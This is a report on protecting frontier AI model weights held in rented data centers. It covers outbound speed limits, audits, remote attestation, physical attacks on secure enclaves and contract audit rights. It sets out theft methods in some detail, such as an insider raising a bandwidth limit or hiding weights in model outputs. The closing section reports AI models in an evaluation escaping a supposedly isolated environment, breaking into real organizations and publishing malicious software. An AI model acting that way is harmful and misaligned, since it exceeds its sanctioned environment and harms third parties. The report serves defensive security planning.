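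Each enclave must fit in one facility. A lab may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and anything too large to send under the speed limit must travel on encrypted drives. A provider therefore couldn't copy the weights automatically to another region when a site fails. The rule also conflicts with how some companies now train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft linking data centers in different places with dedicated fiber to train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

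The provider's staff would notice the personnel rules most. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Vendors need a continuous escort. At least one person vetted at the strictest level must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

Very little of today's cloud business would fit these rules. The draft covers research, training and a lab's internal use of its models, and the protected network has no publicly accessible parts. In *Security*, a talk from the previous May, Thiergart (2025) had asked whether labs could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for running models that it says companies could build today with proven technology. But its fixed software, limited connections and restricted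 physical access would suit national security work, emergency response and pilot projects better than a public chatbot. A lab that sells its best model through several clouds can adopt individual measures from these designs, but it can't claim SL5 for those copies.

The draft's authors are frank about what they don't know. Several of their open questions matter especially in a rented building:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
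- Can encryption secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with two devices from different suppliers in a row?
- How low should the limit on outbound traffic be? The draft sets no number.
- Does an enclave need its own rack, its own room or its own building? A lab that rents part of a hall could meet the first but not the last.
- Will chips with the required protections be available in time?
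- Does self-certification provide meaningful assurance? Under the draft, a company's security chief or the site's security manager can approve the facility. In a rented building, that manager may work for the provider, and the lab would again be relying on the provider's word.

They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, but that is more a question about sabotage than about theft.

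### How long a copy takes to leave

The limit on outbound traffic is the draft's most distinctive defense, because it is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection's speed gives the minimum time needed to copy it out.

The same limit also slows legitimate traffic. The figures in the last column below apply if the machines send only text, at about 200 characters a second for each user.

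| Outbound limit | Time to copy out 2 terabytes | Users it could serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 625 |

A research group could perhaps manage with one megabit per second, though AI agents that write long reports for each other would use it up quickly. But a popular chatbot with half a million simultaneous users needs most of a gigabit per second, and at that speed someone could steal the weights in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. They suggest ways to reduce that output, such as removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

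A thief can also shorten the copying time by compressing the weights. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits and the thief rounds it to four, the file is a quarter of the size. The stolen model would work a little less well, but copying it at one megabit per second would take 46 days instead of 185. If ten enclaves each held a full copy behind a separate one-megabit limit, a thief inside all of them could take a tenth of the uncompressed model from each and finish in 18.5 days. Doing both would take less than five days. Getting into ten enclaves is much harder than getting into one, but a lab should still consider the total number of copies when it sets its limits.

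Delaying an attacker helps more if someone is watching, so the draft adds traffic monitoring and regular tests in which staff try to get data out.

### When the provider runs the switches

All of these times assume that the limit doesn't change without the lab's knowledge. In most rented data centers, the provider runs the network switches and can change their settings. A network administrator could raise the limit from one megabit to one gigabit per second at eight in the evening, copy the weights, and restore the limit soon after midnight. The limit protects the weights against outside hackers and the provider's other staff, but it protects them against this administrator only as well as the provider controls its own staff.

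The SL5 draft calls for a limit enforced in hardware, which is better because no one can raise it by changing a setting. The lab could own the device that enforces it and keep it in a locked cabinet, but the provider would still control the cables around it. Someone could run a second cable past the device or use the management network, which usually has its own cables. To rely on the limit, the lab needs to know every physical connection that leaves the machines.

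The lab can test the one-megabit-per-second limit without waiting 185 days. It can try to send out a large file of random data for an hour and measure how much arrives, which should be no more than 450 megabytes if the limit holds. It can repeat the test on every connection, including the management network.

A speed limit also does not stop a person from removing a disk. Under the draft's rules, large transfers between enclaves have to go by physical drive, so people have a legitimate reason to carry drives out. Encryption protects those drives as long as the key travels separately. The two-person rule also helps, but in a rented hall both people may work for the provider.

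### Weight-specific controls

The table compares the controls that matter most for weights with what auditors usually test. The second column assumes a SOC 2 or FedRAMP assessment that includes the data hall where the weights are held. Reports vary, so a lab should check the one that covers its provider.

| Control | Does a standard audit cover it? | Who operates it in a rented hall | Evidence that it works |
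|---|---|---|---|
| List of every copy, including checkpoints and backups | Rarely by name | Lab, and provider for its own backups | A storage search that finds no unlisted copies |
| Restricted access to checkpoint storage | Yes, if the storage is in scope | Lab sets permissions; provider's administrators may be able to bypass them | A complete list of accounts that can read the files, including the provider's |
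| Limit on outbound traffic | Usually not | Provider, unless the lab owns the device | Timed test transfers on every connection |
| Authorized software only | Partly; auditors test approval of changes more often than what actually runs | Lab above the operating system, provider below it | A failed attempt to run an unapproved program |
| Isolated management controllers | Partly, mostly through user accounts | Provider | An expert's attempt to reach a server from its controller |
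| No unauthorized removal of drives | Partly, through door controls and disposal records | Provider or landlord | A surprise count of drives against the inventory |
| Two people present near the machines | Only if the provider lists it as a control | Provider or landlord | Door records compared with camera footage |
| Detection of weights leaving | General monitoring, but not this event | Provider and lab | A planted dummy file, and the time until someone raises the alarm |
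| Protection against emanations | Rarely outside classified facilities | Whoever builds and runs the hall | Measurements by a specialist |
| Response plan for stolen weights | General incident plans only | Provider and lab | A joint exercise with a decision to cut off the machines |

The provider or landlord is at least partly responsible for every row in the table. Confidential computing may reduce the lab's dependence on them for software and memory, but the lab can't use it to count the drives.

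Some of the tests in the last column could disrupt service for other customers, so a provider may reasonably insist on planning them in advance. The drive count is the exception, because it is of little use if staff know the date.

### How far existing standards can stretch

Existing standards still cover many of the risks to model weights, and people can extend them. Most thefts would involve a stolen login, a careless administrator or an unlocked door, and auditors know how to test for those. According to SecurityWeek, Lava Labs ranked the ten main security risks in AI infrastructure and found that traditional and AI data centers have largely similar risks, although AI makes some of them easier to exploit and more damaging.

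The SL5 draft supports the reply. It is an overlay, meaning that it takes controls from NIST's catalog and adds instructions to them. The catalog already had controls for approved software, two-person authorization, escorts and emanations, as well as one that requires an organization to prevent data theft over the network and to test whether it can. The draft adds the hardware speed limit to that last control. A provider that already follows NIST's catalog would therefore not be starting again, though some of the additions, such as shielded racks, are expensive.

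The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls matrix goes further. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* directs auditors to examine how a cloud company stores model files, who can access them, whether it logs that access, and how it secures transfers. Auditors should also confirm that customers have contractual rights to audit physical access and that the provider regularly shares its door logs with them, both of which would be useful to a lab.

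These guidelines still need work. They tell an auditor to "check procedures for secure transfer of model artifacts" but give no threshold for what counts as secure. Most of the steps under the heading for monitoring a model's output are about synchronizing computer clocks, which looks like text pasted in by mistake from another control. The Cloud Security Alliance's companion *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June, tells auditors to check that developers sign their weights and checkpoints. A signature can reveal that someone has altered a file, but not that someone has copied it.

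NIST's draft could have more influence than any of these. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that the draft is voluntary for private companies, but that earlier NIST publications became requirements in government contracts. It also notes that the draft's security measures require more of data center operators than of their customers. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centers can already impose a speed limit on data transfers at their network gateways.

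But Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the building, the staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, so their draft has little on technicians and drives. Without waiting for that work, a lab that is a large customer could ask its provider to add a traffic limit, a drive count or a two-person rule to next year's SOC 2 description.

NIST's control on data theft lets each organization decide how often to test, and the SL5 draft also leaves the frequency blank. If the provider chooses it, one test every three years could satisfy the control. The lab therefore needs to agree with the provider on the speed, the number of people and the frequency of tests before the auditor arrives.

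## Evidence from the hardware itself

Remote attestation depends less on the provider's cooperation and honesty than audit reports, certificates and most of the tests described so far. A chip in the provider's server signs a statement about the software the server is running, using a key that the provider should not be able to copy. The lab checks the signature on its own computers and withholds the decryption key for the model weights if anything is wrong.

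Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware-protected memory. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's administrative tools, as elsiejang1 explains in the Substack post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes secure enclaves as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If a lab rents NVIDIA machines from Microsoft, Microsoft runs them, Intel and NVIDIA secure them, and the lab decides which software can access the weights.

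In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic for AWS.

### Remote attestation step by step

The details vary by manufacturer. On a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU (the type of chip that does most of the work in AI), attestation goes roughly like this:

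1. AMD builds a unique secret into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from it, and AMD issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine with the lab's software. A small security processor inside the AMD chip measures what it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
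3. The lab asks for a report and sends a random number with the request, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The security processor signs a statement containing the number, the measurement, the machine's settings and its firmware versions.
4. The GPU signs its own report, confirming that it is genuine and in confidential mode.
5. The lab traces both signatures back to the manufacturers' root keys. It compares the measurement with the one it calculated from the software it approved.
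6. If everything matches, the lab sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the provider has only an encrypted file.

*C8s* (2026) describes a design for running clusters of confidential machines. The design combines evidence from each machine's processor and GPU into one report, which a verification service checks before treating the machine as trusted.

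A matching report identifies the software but doesn't show that it's safe. If the lab approves a program with a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory, the report will still match. The measurement also describes the software only at start-up, so it won't reveal a later break-in. According to elsiejang1, RAND therefore also requires at SL4 that the key originate inside the protected environment and never leave it, and that the environment run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The environment must also resist physical attack, but RAND said in 2024 that GPUs did not.

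### What each kind of evidence leaves out

| | Audit report | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | A sample from the system in scope | The machine asking for the key |
| Time covered | A period that ended weeks or months ago | The moment the software started |
| Who produces it | An auditor the provider pays | A chip, with a key its manufacturer certifies |
| Software running | Mostly whether staff approved changes | A fingerprint of what the machine loaded |
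| Staff, doors and drives | Yes, if they are in scope | Nothing |
| If the check fails | The lab may read about an exception months later | The lab withholds the key |

Attestation is much better evidence about software, because the lab can check every machine each time it starts instead of relying on a sample.

Attestation can't show whether anyone vetted the technicians or whether an unauthorized person was in the data hall. Its results also depend on nobody having tampered with the hardware, so the lab still needs the door records, escorts and inspections that auditors examine.

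### Which AI chips support it

The AI chips also hold the weights, so protected memory on the main processor is not enough. In early 2026, elsiejang1 compared the public documentation for the main AI chips and found that only NVIDIA's chips offered confidential computing on the chip itself.

| AI chip | Support on the chip itself | What a lab should know |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Yes, since 2023 | Not suitable for large-scale training |
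| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | Also encrypts traffic between linked GPUs |
| Google TPU | No | Google can protect the main processor beside it, and also rents out NVIDIA GPUs |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | Amazon's Nitro system isolates the host and can attest to its software |
| AMD Instinct | No | An AMD main processor can extend its protection to the GPU over an encrypted link |

A Google representative confirmed the gap in TPUs at a workshop in October 2025 and said that more demand might lead the company to plan for the feature. NVIDIA had started its own research six years earlier because one customer asked. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Trainium among the hardware that confidential computing projects can use today. However, they paired the MI300 with SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's main processors, and Trainium with Nitro, so the list doesn't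 establish that either chip protects its own memory. A lab should ask about the exact chip model it rents, since support may have changed during the year.

The gap matters greatly to Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. In a June 2025 paper, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, described a fallback for chips without their own protection. The main processor's protected environment acts as a bridge to the AI chip. They acknowledged that this approach was not completely secure.

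Even if Google and Amazon add full attestation support to TPUs and Trainium, each company would be vouching for a chip that it designed and that sits in its own data center. The lab would be using a key from one part of the company to check another part. That would still help against a rogue technician, but not against an executive with authority over both parts.

### The cost in speed

The best measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares the same work with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs.

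| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with unpatched standard software | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

One of the two main causes of the slowdown is that protection adds about 12 microseconds to every command the main processor sends to a GPU. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay, so a provider that quotes a 40% performance penalty may just have badly configured software.

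The second cause, which is harder to remove, is that GPUs sharing a model exchange data constantly, and encrypting that traffic slows their links by about 10 to 18%. Training slows the most because it involves so much of this traffic. At the measured rate, a 100-day training run would take roughly 11 to 15 days longer, a delay that would matter to a lab racing its competitors.

The measurements cover only one server. Its eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a 2-terabyte model would need a second server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, and a frontier training run uses thousands of servers. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and assumed the system was secure. Confidential mode also turns off some tools engineers normally use, including detailed performance tracing and precise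 timers, because they could leak information.

### What the lab still has to trust

A lab that uses attestation relies less on the provider and more on the chip makers, which design the protections, control the root keys and certify each chip. If someone stole a root key, or a government compelled a manufacturer to misuse one, a fake chip could produce a report that passes verification. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to facts about AI models, explicitly assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly, and it excludes attackers who tamper with the memory connections or swap GPUs.

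**Firmware.** Manufacturers regularly fix flaws in a chip's firmware, so the lab needs to know that the report gives the true version. AMD links the signing key to the version number. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret seed, *s*₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

*s*₂₅₄ = *H*(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = *H*(*s*₂₅₄), and so on.

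Firmware with version number *v* receives only *s*ᵥ. It can calculate the values for older versions by hashing again, but not those for newer ones. A hacker who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign a report as version 11.

The scheme fails if anyone learns the seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Someone with the seed can sign attestation reports as any version, including one that contains all of AMD's fixes. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued a security brief about it. A lab can't tell from an attestation report whether someone has already extracted that chip's seed, so the safest course is not to send keys to Milan machines.

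Newer attacks have not needed physical access either. *Mior* (September 2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor could read and change memory that SEV-SNP was meant to protect, or forge valid reports. The provider controls the hypervisor, so one of its administrators might be able to do this remotely. The lab should keep its own list of acceptable chips and firmware and update it whenever researchers publish a new attack.

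A checking service compares the attestation report with the approved measurement and releases the key if they match. If the provider runs that service, the lab is again relying on the provider's word, because an administrator could put a program that copies the weights on the approved list. The lab should run the service outside the provider's control and require two of its own employees to approve changes to the list. This takes some engineering because the industry has no common attestation standard, so a lab with several kinds of chip needs a different check for each.

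A valid attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into connections that rely on attestation. An attacker could let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. In the worst case, a lab could send its key to a machine it hadn't approved. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

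### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Four attacks in about a year showed that someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its protections cheaply. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected older servers. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the next attack, both were specific to the company's third-generation Xeon platforms. The other two worked on current hardware.

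| | TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDRop, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google |
| Products | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly NVIDIA's attestation | Intel Scalable SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Most serious result for a lab | Unprotected GPU work passed NVIDIA's attestation | A machine under the attacker's control passed Intel's attestation |
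| Chip makers | Intel and AMD called such attacks out of scope | Researchers gave Intel and AMD advance notice |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000. They bought theirs second-hand. DDRop's $159 cost excludes labor and research and is based on building ten at once, but the parts would clearly not stop a thief who wants a frontier model.

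In TEE.fail, researchers forged the Intel report that NVIDIA's system relies on and passed off a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. They did not break NVIDIA's GPU directly. A lab that checks two valid reports should therefore also ask for proof that they came from the same server.

The DDRop attack's results depend partly on how the provider sets up Intel's TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read another customer's protected memory only in the default mode. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger optional mode would still let attackers forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. That forgery alone could be enough to steal weights, because a lab that receives a convincing report from the attacker's machine will send it the decryption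 key.

SecurityWeek notes that Intel and AMD both published advisories on TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither planned to issue a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors. The researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future and advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

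### The provider insider's advantage

That advice is reasonable for a hospital that mainly fears outside hackers, but it is little help to a lab that adopted confidential computing because it did not fully trust its cloud provider. In their list of people who might get the access an attack requires, De Meulemeester and colleagues put data center insiders first, including technicians, system administrators and contractors. They also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

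*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at a Google data center. According to the post, only this security keeps an attacker with about $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes from getting the attestation keys. These controls help against outsiders, but a technician who works there passes through all six layers routinely.

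However, a DDRop attacker needs both a short visit to the server and control of its system software. Many employees at a large provider may have one kind of access but not both.

| Provider insider | What protects the weights |
|---|---|
| Remote administrator who can't enter the hall | The chip and its firmware, if no software flaw is available |
| Technician with no administrator login | The separation between technicians and administrators |
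| Technician and administrator working together | Detection of tampering, through inspections and cameras |
| Executive who can give orders to both | Little beyond the staff's willingness to refuse |

The lab can therefore ask an auditor to compare the list of people who can enter the hall with the list of accounts that control its servers, and to report every name on both. A provider that keeps the two groups apart gets far more protection from confidential computing than one where the same engineer repairs a server and administers it. The lab should also ask how someone moves from one group to the other, since a patient insider might apply for a transfer.

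Chuang and colleagues describe two further defenses that some users have begun to adopt. A user can verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or release secrets only to individual processors on an approved list. A lab could have someone inspect its rented servers on delivery and record their processors, then release secrets only to those. This would make it harder to divert the key to a machine outside the facility. It would not help if an insider later tampered with an approved server, so the lab would also need repeated inspections or seals that reveal when someone has opened the case.

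Confidential computing is still worth having when the provider is a possible attacker because, if the firmware is secure, a thief needs someone inside the data hall. Fewer people have that access, and guards and cameras can watch them. Without confidential computing, a single administrator may be able to read the weights from another country and leave little trace.

### The secure weight module

One proposed defense against physical attacks is a new hardware device called a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure. Today's trusted execution environments protect part of a general-purpose computer, so they depend on dozens of other components. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would accept only a small set of instructions for running the model, none of which would output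 the weights.

Banks already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant boxes called hardware security modules. Keys are tiny and need only fairly simple chips, but a module for model weights needs something close to a full GPU inside. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance that could withstand a well-resourced state would take 18 months to 4 years. They think a complete module is probably several years away, and suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%.

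Chip makers already sell tamper resistance for smaller devices. In November 2026, AMD announced Versal chips that resist sophisticated physical attacks (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). The chips belong to AMD's "AI Edge" series, which is for equipment outside data centers, and can't replace the GPUs that run frontier models.

Even a perfect module would not prevent every kind of model theft. The proposal covers running a finished model, so checkpoints would still need protection during training. The module also could not stop distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail the answers reveal and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they describe distillation as an open problem. The lab would also have to decide who holds the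 module's keys. The chip maker usually holds them in current systems, and a lab worried about state actors may want a different arrangement.

### Inference verification

Another kind of technical evidence concerns which model produced an answer. Customers usually can't tell whether they got the model they asked for, and its name doesn't reliably identify the weights used. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied the identifying code that OpenAI attaches to its responses. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name referred consistently enough to one system, even when it included a date. They suggest attestation by the provider or "fingerprinting," in which an outsider tries to recognize a model from its behavior.

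In an October 19, 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote that it had built a prototype for its own use that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of small pieces of text that its models read and write. The signatures revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch." Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it aims for high assurance in the integrity of that traffic, and mathematical proof is only one way to get it.

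Such a check could reveal that someone had replaced the model with a cheaper one or altered its weights, but not that someone had copied the weights. If an insider at the provider copies them and leaves the originals in place, every answer still comes from the right weights and every check passes.

Verification might also help against an unusual kind of theft, in which a thief gets around a limit on outbound traffic by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's answers, which have to leave the building anyway. The altered text might differ from what the model would have written, and verification could detect that.

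In the same update, Anthropic added goals for data center physical security and platform security, with a target date of July 1, 2027. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more bare-metal machines.

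## Contract rights, shared audits and direct tests

Even after reading every audit report and checking every chip's signed statement, a lab may not know whether one engineer can both enter the data hall and administer its servers. To find out, it has to ask the provider for more than the standard evidence. The provider may refuse, so the lab should ask before it signs the contract and moves its model weights.

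The table lists the main requests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Request | What it can show | Why a provider resists | Common compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | What the provider will commit to on paper | Staff time, and liability for a wrong answer | A standard questionnaire and a call about a few extra questions |
| The unredacted report | Exceptions, attack-test findings and open weaknesses | A leak would help attackers | Reading it on the provider's screen, with no copies |
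| Incident and change notices | What has happened since the last report | False alarms, and other customers' secrets | Notice of confirmed events that affect the lab, by a deadline |
| A right to audit | Whatever the lab's auditors choose to examine | Disruption, and risk to other customers | One visit a year with an agreed scope, or a shared audit |
| An inspector both sides trust | Answers that depend on the provider's secrets | The inspector still learns the secrets | The inspector reports conclusions without details |
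| An agreed attack exercise | Whether a particular attack works | It could cause an outage or reach other customers | An attack on the lab's own section, which either side can stop |
| The lab's own guards or cage | Who touches the machines | Repairs take longer, and strangers work in the building | A locked cage that the provider's staff enter with an escort |
| Machines or buildings the lab controls | Nearly everything the provider used to run | It loses business or control of its equipment | A separate hall, or bare-metal machines |

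### Answers, documents and notices

Written answers are most useful when someone can check them later. For example, the lab can ask, "How many people can both enter hall 3 and log in to its servers beneath our operating system?" An inspector can then compare the number with the access lists. A provider can too easily answer yes to a general question such as "Do you restrict access to our servers?" The lab can also make the provider liable in the contract for false answers, which gives the provider a reason to check before replying, though damages would not undo the theft of model weights.

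Providers often share only a summary of their latest penetration test. The full report describes what the testers tried and which vulnerabilities remain unfixed. That information would help an attacker even more than it would help a lab, so the provider's caution is reasonable. Reading the full report on the provider's screen is a good compromise if the lab sends someone who knows what to look for.

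A lab can borrow wording for notice terms from the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed how financial firms manage technology risk since January 2025. The act, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires a bank's contract to name the regions or countries where the provider will store its data, and the provider must announce any planned move. If an incident affects the bank's service, the provider must help at no extra charge or at a price fixed beforehand. A lab would need to tighten the location term, because a provider could move weights to a new building with new guards without leaving the region.

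### The right to audit

DORA goes further when a service supports a "critical or important" function, such as a bank's payments. The contract must then give the bank "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit." The bank can send its own staff or an outside auditor, and they can copy important documents on site. The bank's regulator has the same rights, and the provider may not undermine these rights through other terms or policies.

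The act's next provision weakens this right considerably. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the provider can agree on a different level of assurance. AWS refuses tours for that reason, so a cloud company could raise the same objection whenever a bank asks to enter a shared hall. The right's value then depends on what the bank accepts instead. In a question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, someone also argued that the word "unrestricted" seemed to contradict a national law on communications services.

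The European Commission added detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024). Before signing a contract, a bank must assess whether the provider agrees to terms that make audits, including on-site audits, possible in practice. The bank may also use the provider's audit reports and certificates, and should combine several kinds of evidence where appropriate.

A lab has none of these rights against its compute provider, because it isn't a financial firm. It may still benefit indirectly. A bank that uses an AI model for a critical function has to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service. A lab that wants such banks as customers could cite their requirements when it asks its cloud provider for audit terms.

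### How European banks share an audit

European banks formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which sends one team of auditors on behalf of many customers, so that each bank would not have to send its own. Girg and Bahnemann (2018), of the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, presented the idea in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*. According to Google Cloud, the group had 39 members by April 2021. Google Cloud had completed its 2020 audit entirely remotely because of the pandemic.

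AWS said its 2023 audit was the group's fifth in five years. The 2024 audit ran from February to December, and AWS says all the fieldwork took place at two AWS sites, one in Europe and one in North America. The auditors examined several things a lab would care about, including how AWS manages privileged users, suppliers and staff who join or leave. They used the Cloud Security Alliance's general controls matrix, not its AI version.

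AWS published the audit coordinators' praise but none of their findings, and did not say whether the two locations were data centers or offices. The audit is good evidence that a cloud company will let in a determined group of customers backed by regulators, but it gives anyone outside the group little evidence about AWS's security.

*Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, an industry submission to the European Banking Authority, argues that pooled audits cut costs and duplication because the customers and the provider agree on the scope and method. A provider that helps set the scope can exclude subjects it doesn't want examined, so the customers need to agree on their own questions first. Setting up a group of customers can also take years. According to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, a London IT association began looking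 into pooled audits five years before it announced a global audit of a major cloud provider with the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

AI labs could do something similar. If five labs each rented from the same five providers, auditing separately would take 25 audits a year, while sharing would take five. But the labs are rivals, and a joint team would learn how much computing each one rents and where. Google would be both a member and one of the providers being audited.

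An inspector whom all sides trust could deal with much of this. The labs would submit questions, and the inspector would see the provider's records but report only the answers. For example, the inspector could compare the list of people with hall access to the list of people with administrator accounts and report that three names appear on both. DORA allows something similar for very small financial firms, which may delegate their audit rights to an independent third party. However, the provider appoints that party. A lab should insist on a veto over the choice of inspector, split the fee, and have the inspector report to both sides at the same time.

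### Direct supervision by regulators

DORA also lets European regulators directly supervise a technology company if enough of the financial system depends on it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities chose the first group. They collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, assessed how critical each provider was and how easily customers could replace it, and heard the companies' objections. On November 18, 2025, they designated 19 companies. *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a summary by the law firm TLT, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and data center operators among them.

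A lead overseer can demand documents from these companies, investigate them, inspect their premises and make recommendations. A company that doesn't cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months (Springlex, 2022). For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. The penalty enforces the overseer's requests for information and access, but it doesn't force a company to adopt the recommendations.

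Many of the machines that hold frontier weights are in the United States, where the overseer has less power. *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022) allows it to inspect premises outside the EU only if it can't do its job through the company's European subsidiary or sites, the company consents, and the local authorities don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts about this in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*.

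There is little evidence yet of whether supervision works, because it is so new. The authorities had set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and were drafting plans for 2026, according to PwC Legal (2026). Their first incident report counted 3,383 major incidents at financial firms in 2025, nearly a third of which began with a failure at a third party, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. That share explains why regulators care about suppliers, but there is no earlier count to compare it with, so it can't be used to judge whether supervising them helps.

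AI labs may soon come under the same regime. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest. There is no timetable, but DORA allows a company to apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months.

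Designating Anthropic would let inspectors examine Anthropic. Its three largest cloud providers are already designated, but their supervision offers a lab limited assurance. DORA's main purpose is to keep financial services running, and a thief can copy a model without disrupting its operation. An overseer who checks how AWS protects bank data from AWS staff will look at many of the controls that also protect model weights, but a lab has no right to read the results.

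### An isolated environment that was online

A provider can sincerely promise that a system is isolated and be wrong. Anthropic described an example in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). Its models reached the internet from, or while working with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote Anthropic's paper on confidential inference. The models then broke into the real systems of three organizations.

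Irregular was an evaluation contractor helping to measure how well the models could hack, not a compute provider. Nobody stole any weights, and Anthropic says the models did not copy themselves anywhere. The case is still relevant to rented data centers because Anthropic depended on a control in another company's environment and had not tested it well enough.

Each model had instructions to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15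 real systems.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an isolated environment. Only six of the runs were involved. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic had until then generally reviewed a sample of transcripts after the runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six. Trying to load a website from an affected machine would have revealed the problem in less than a minute.

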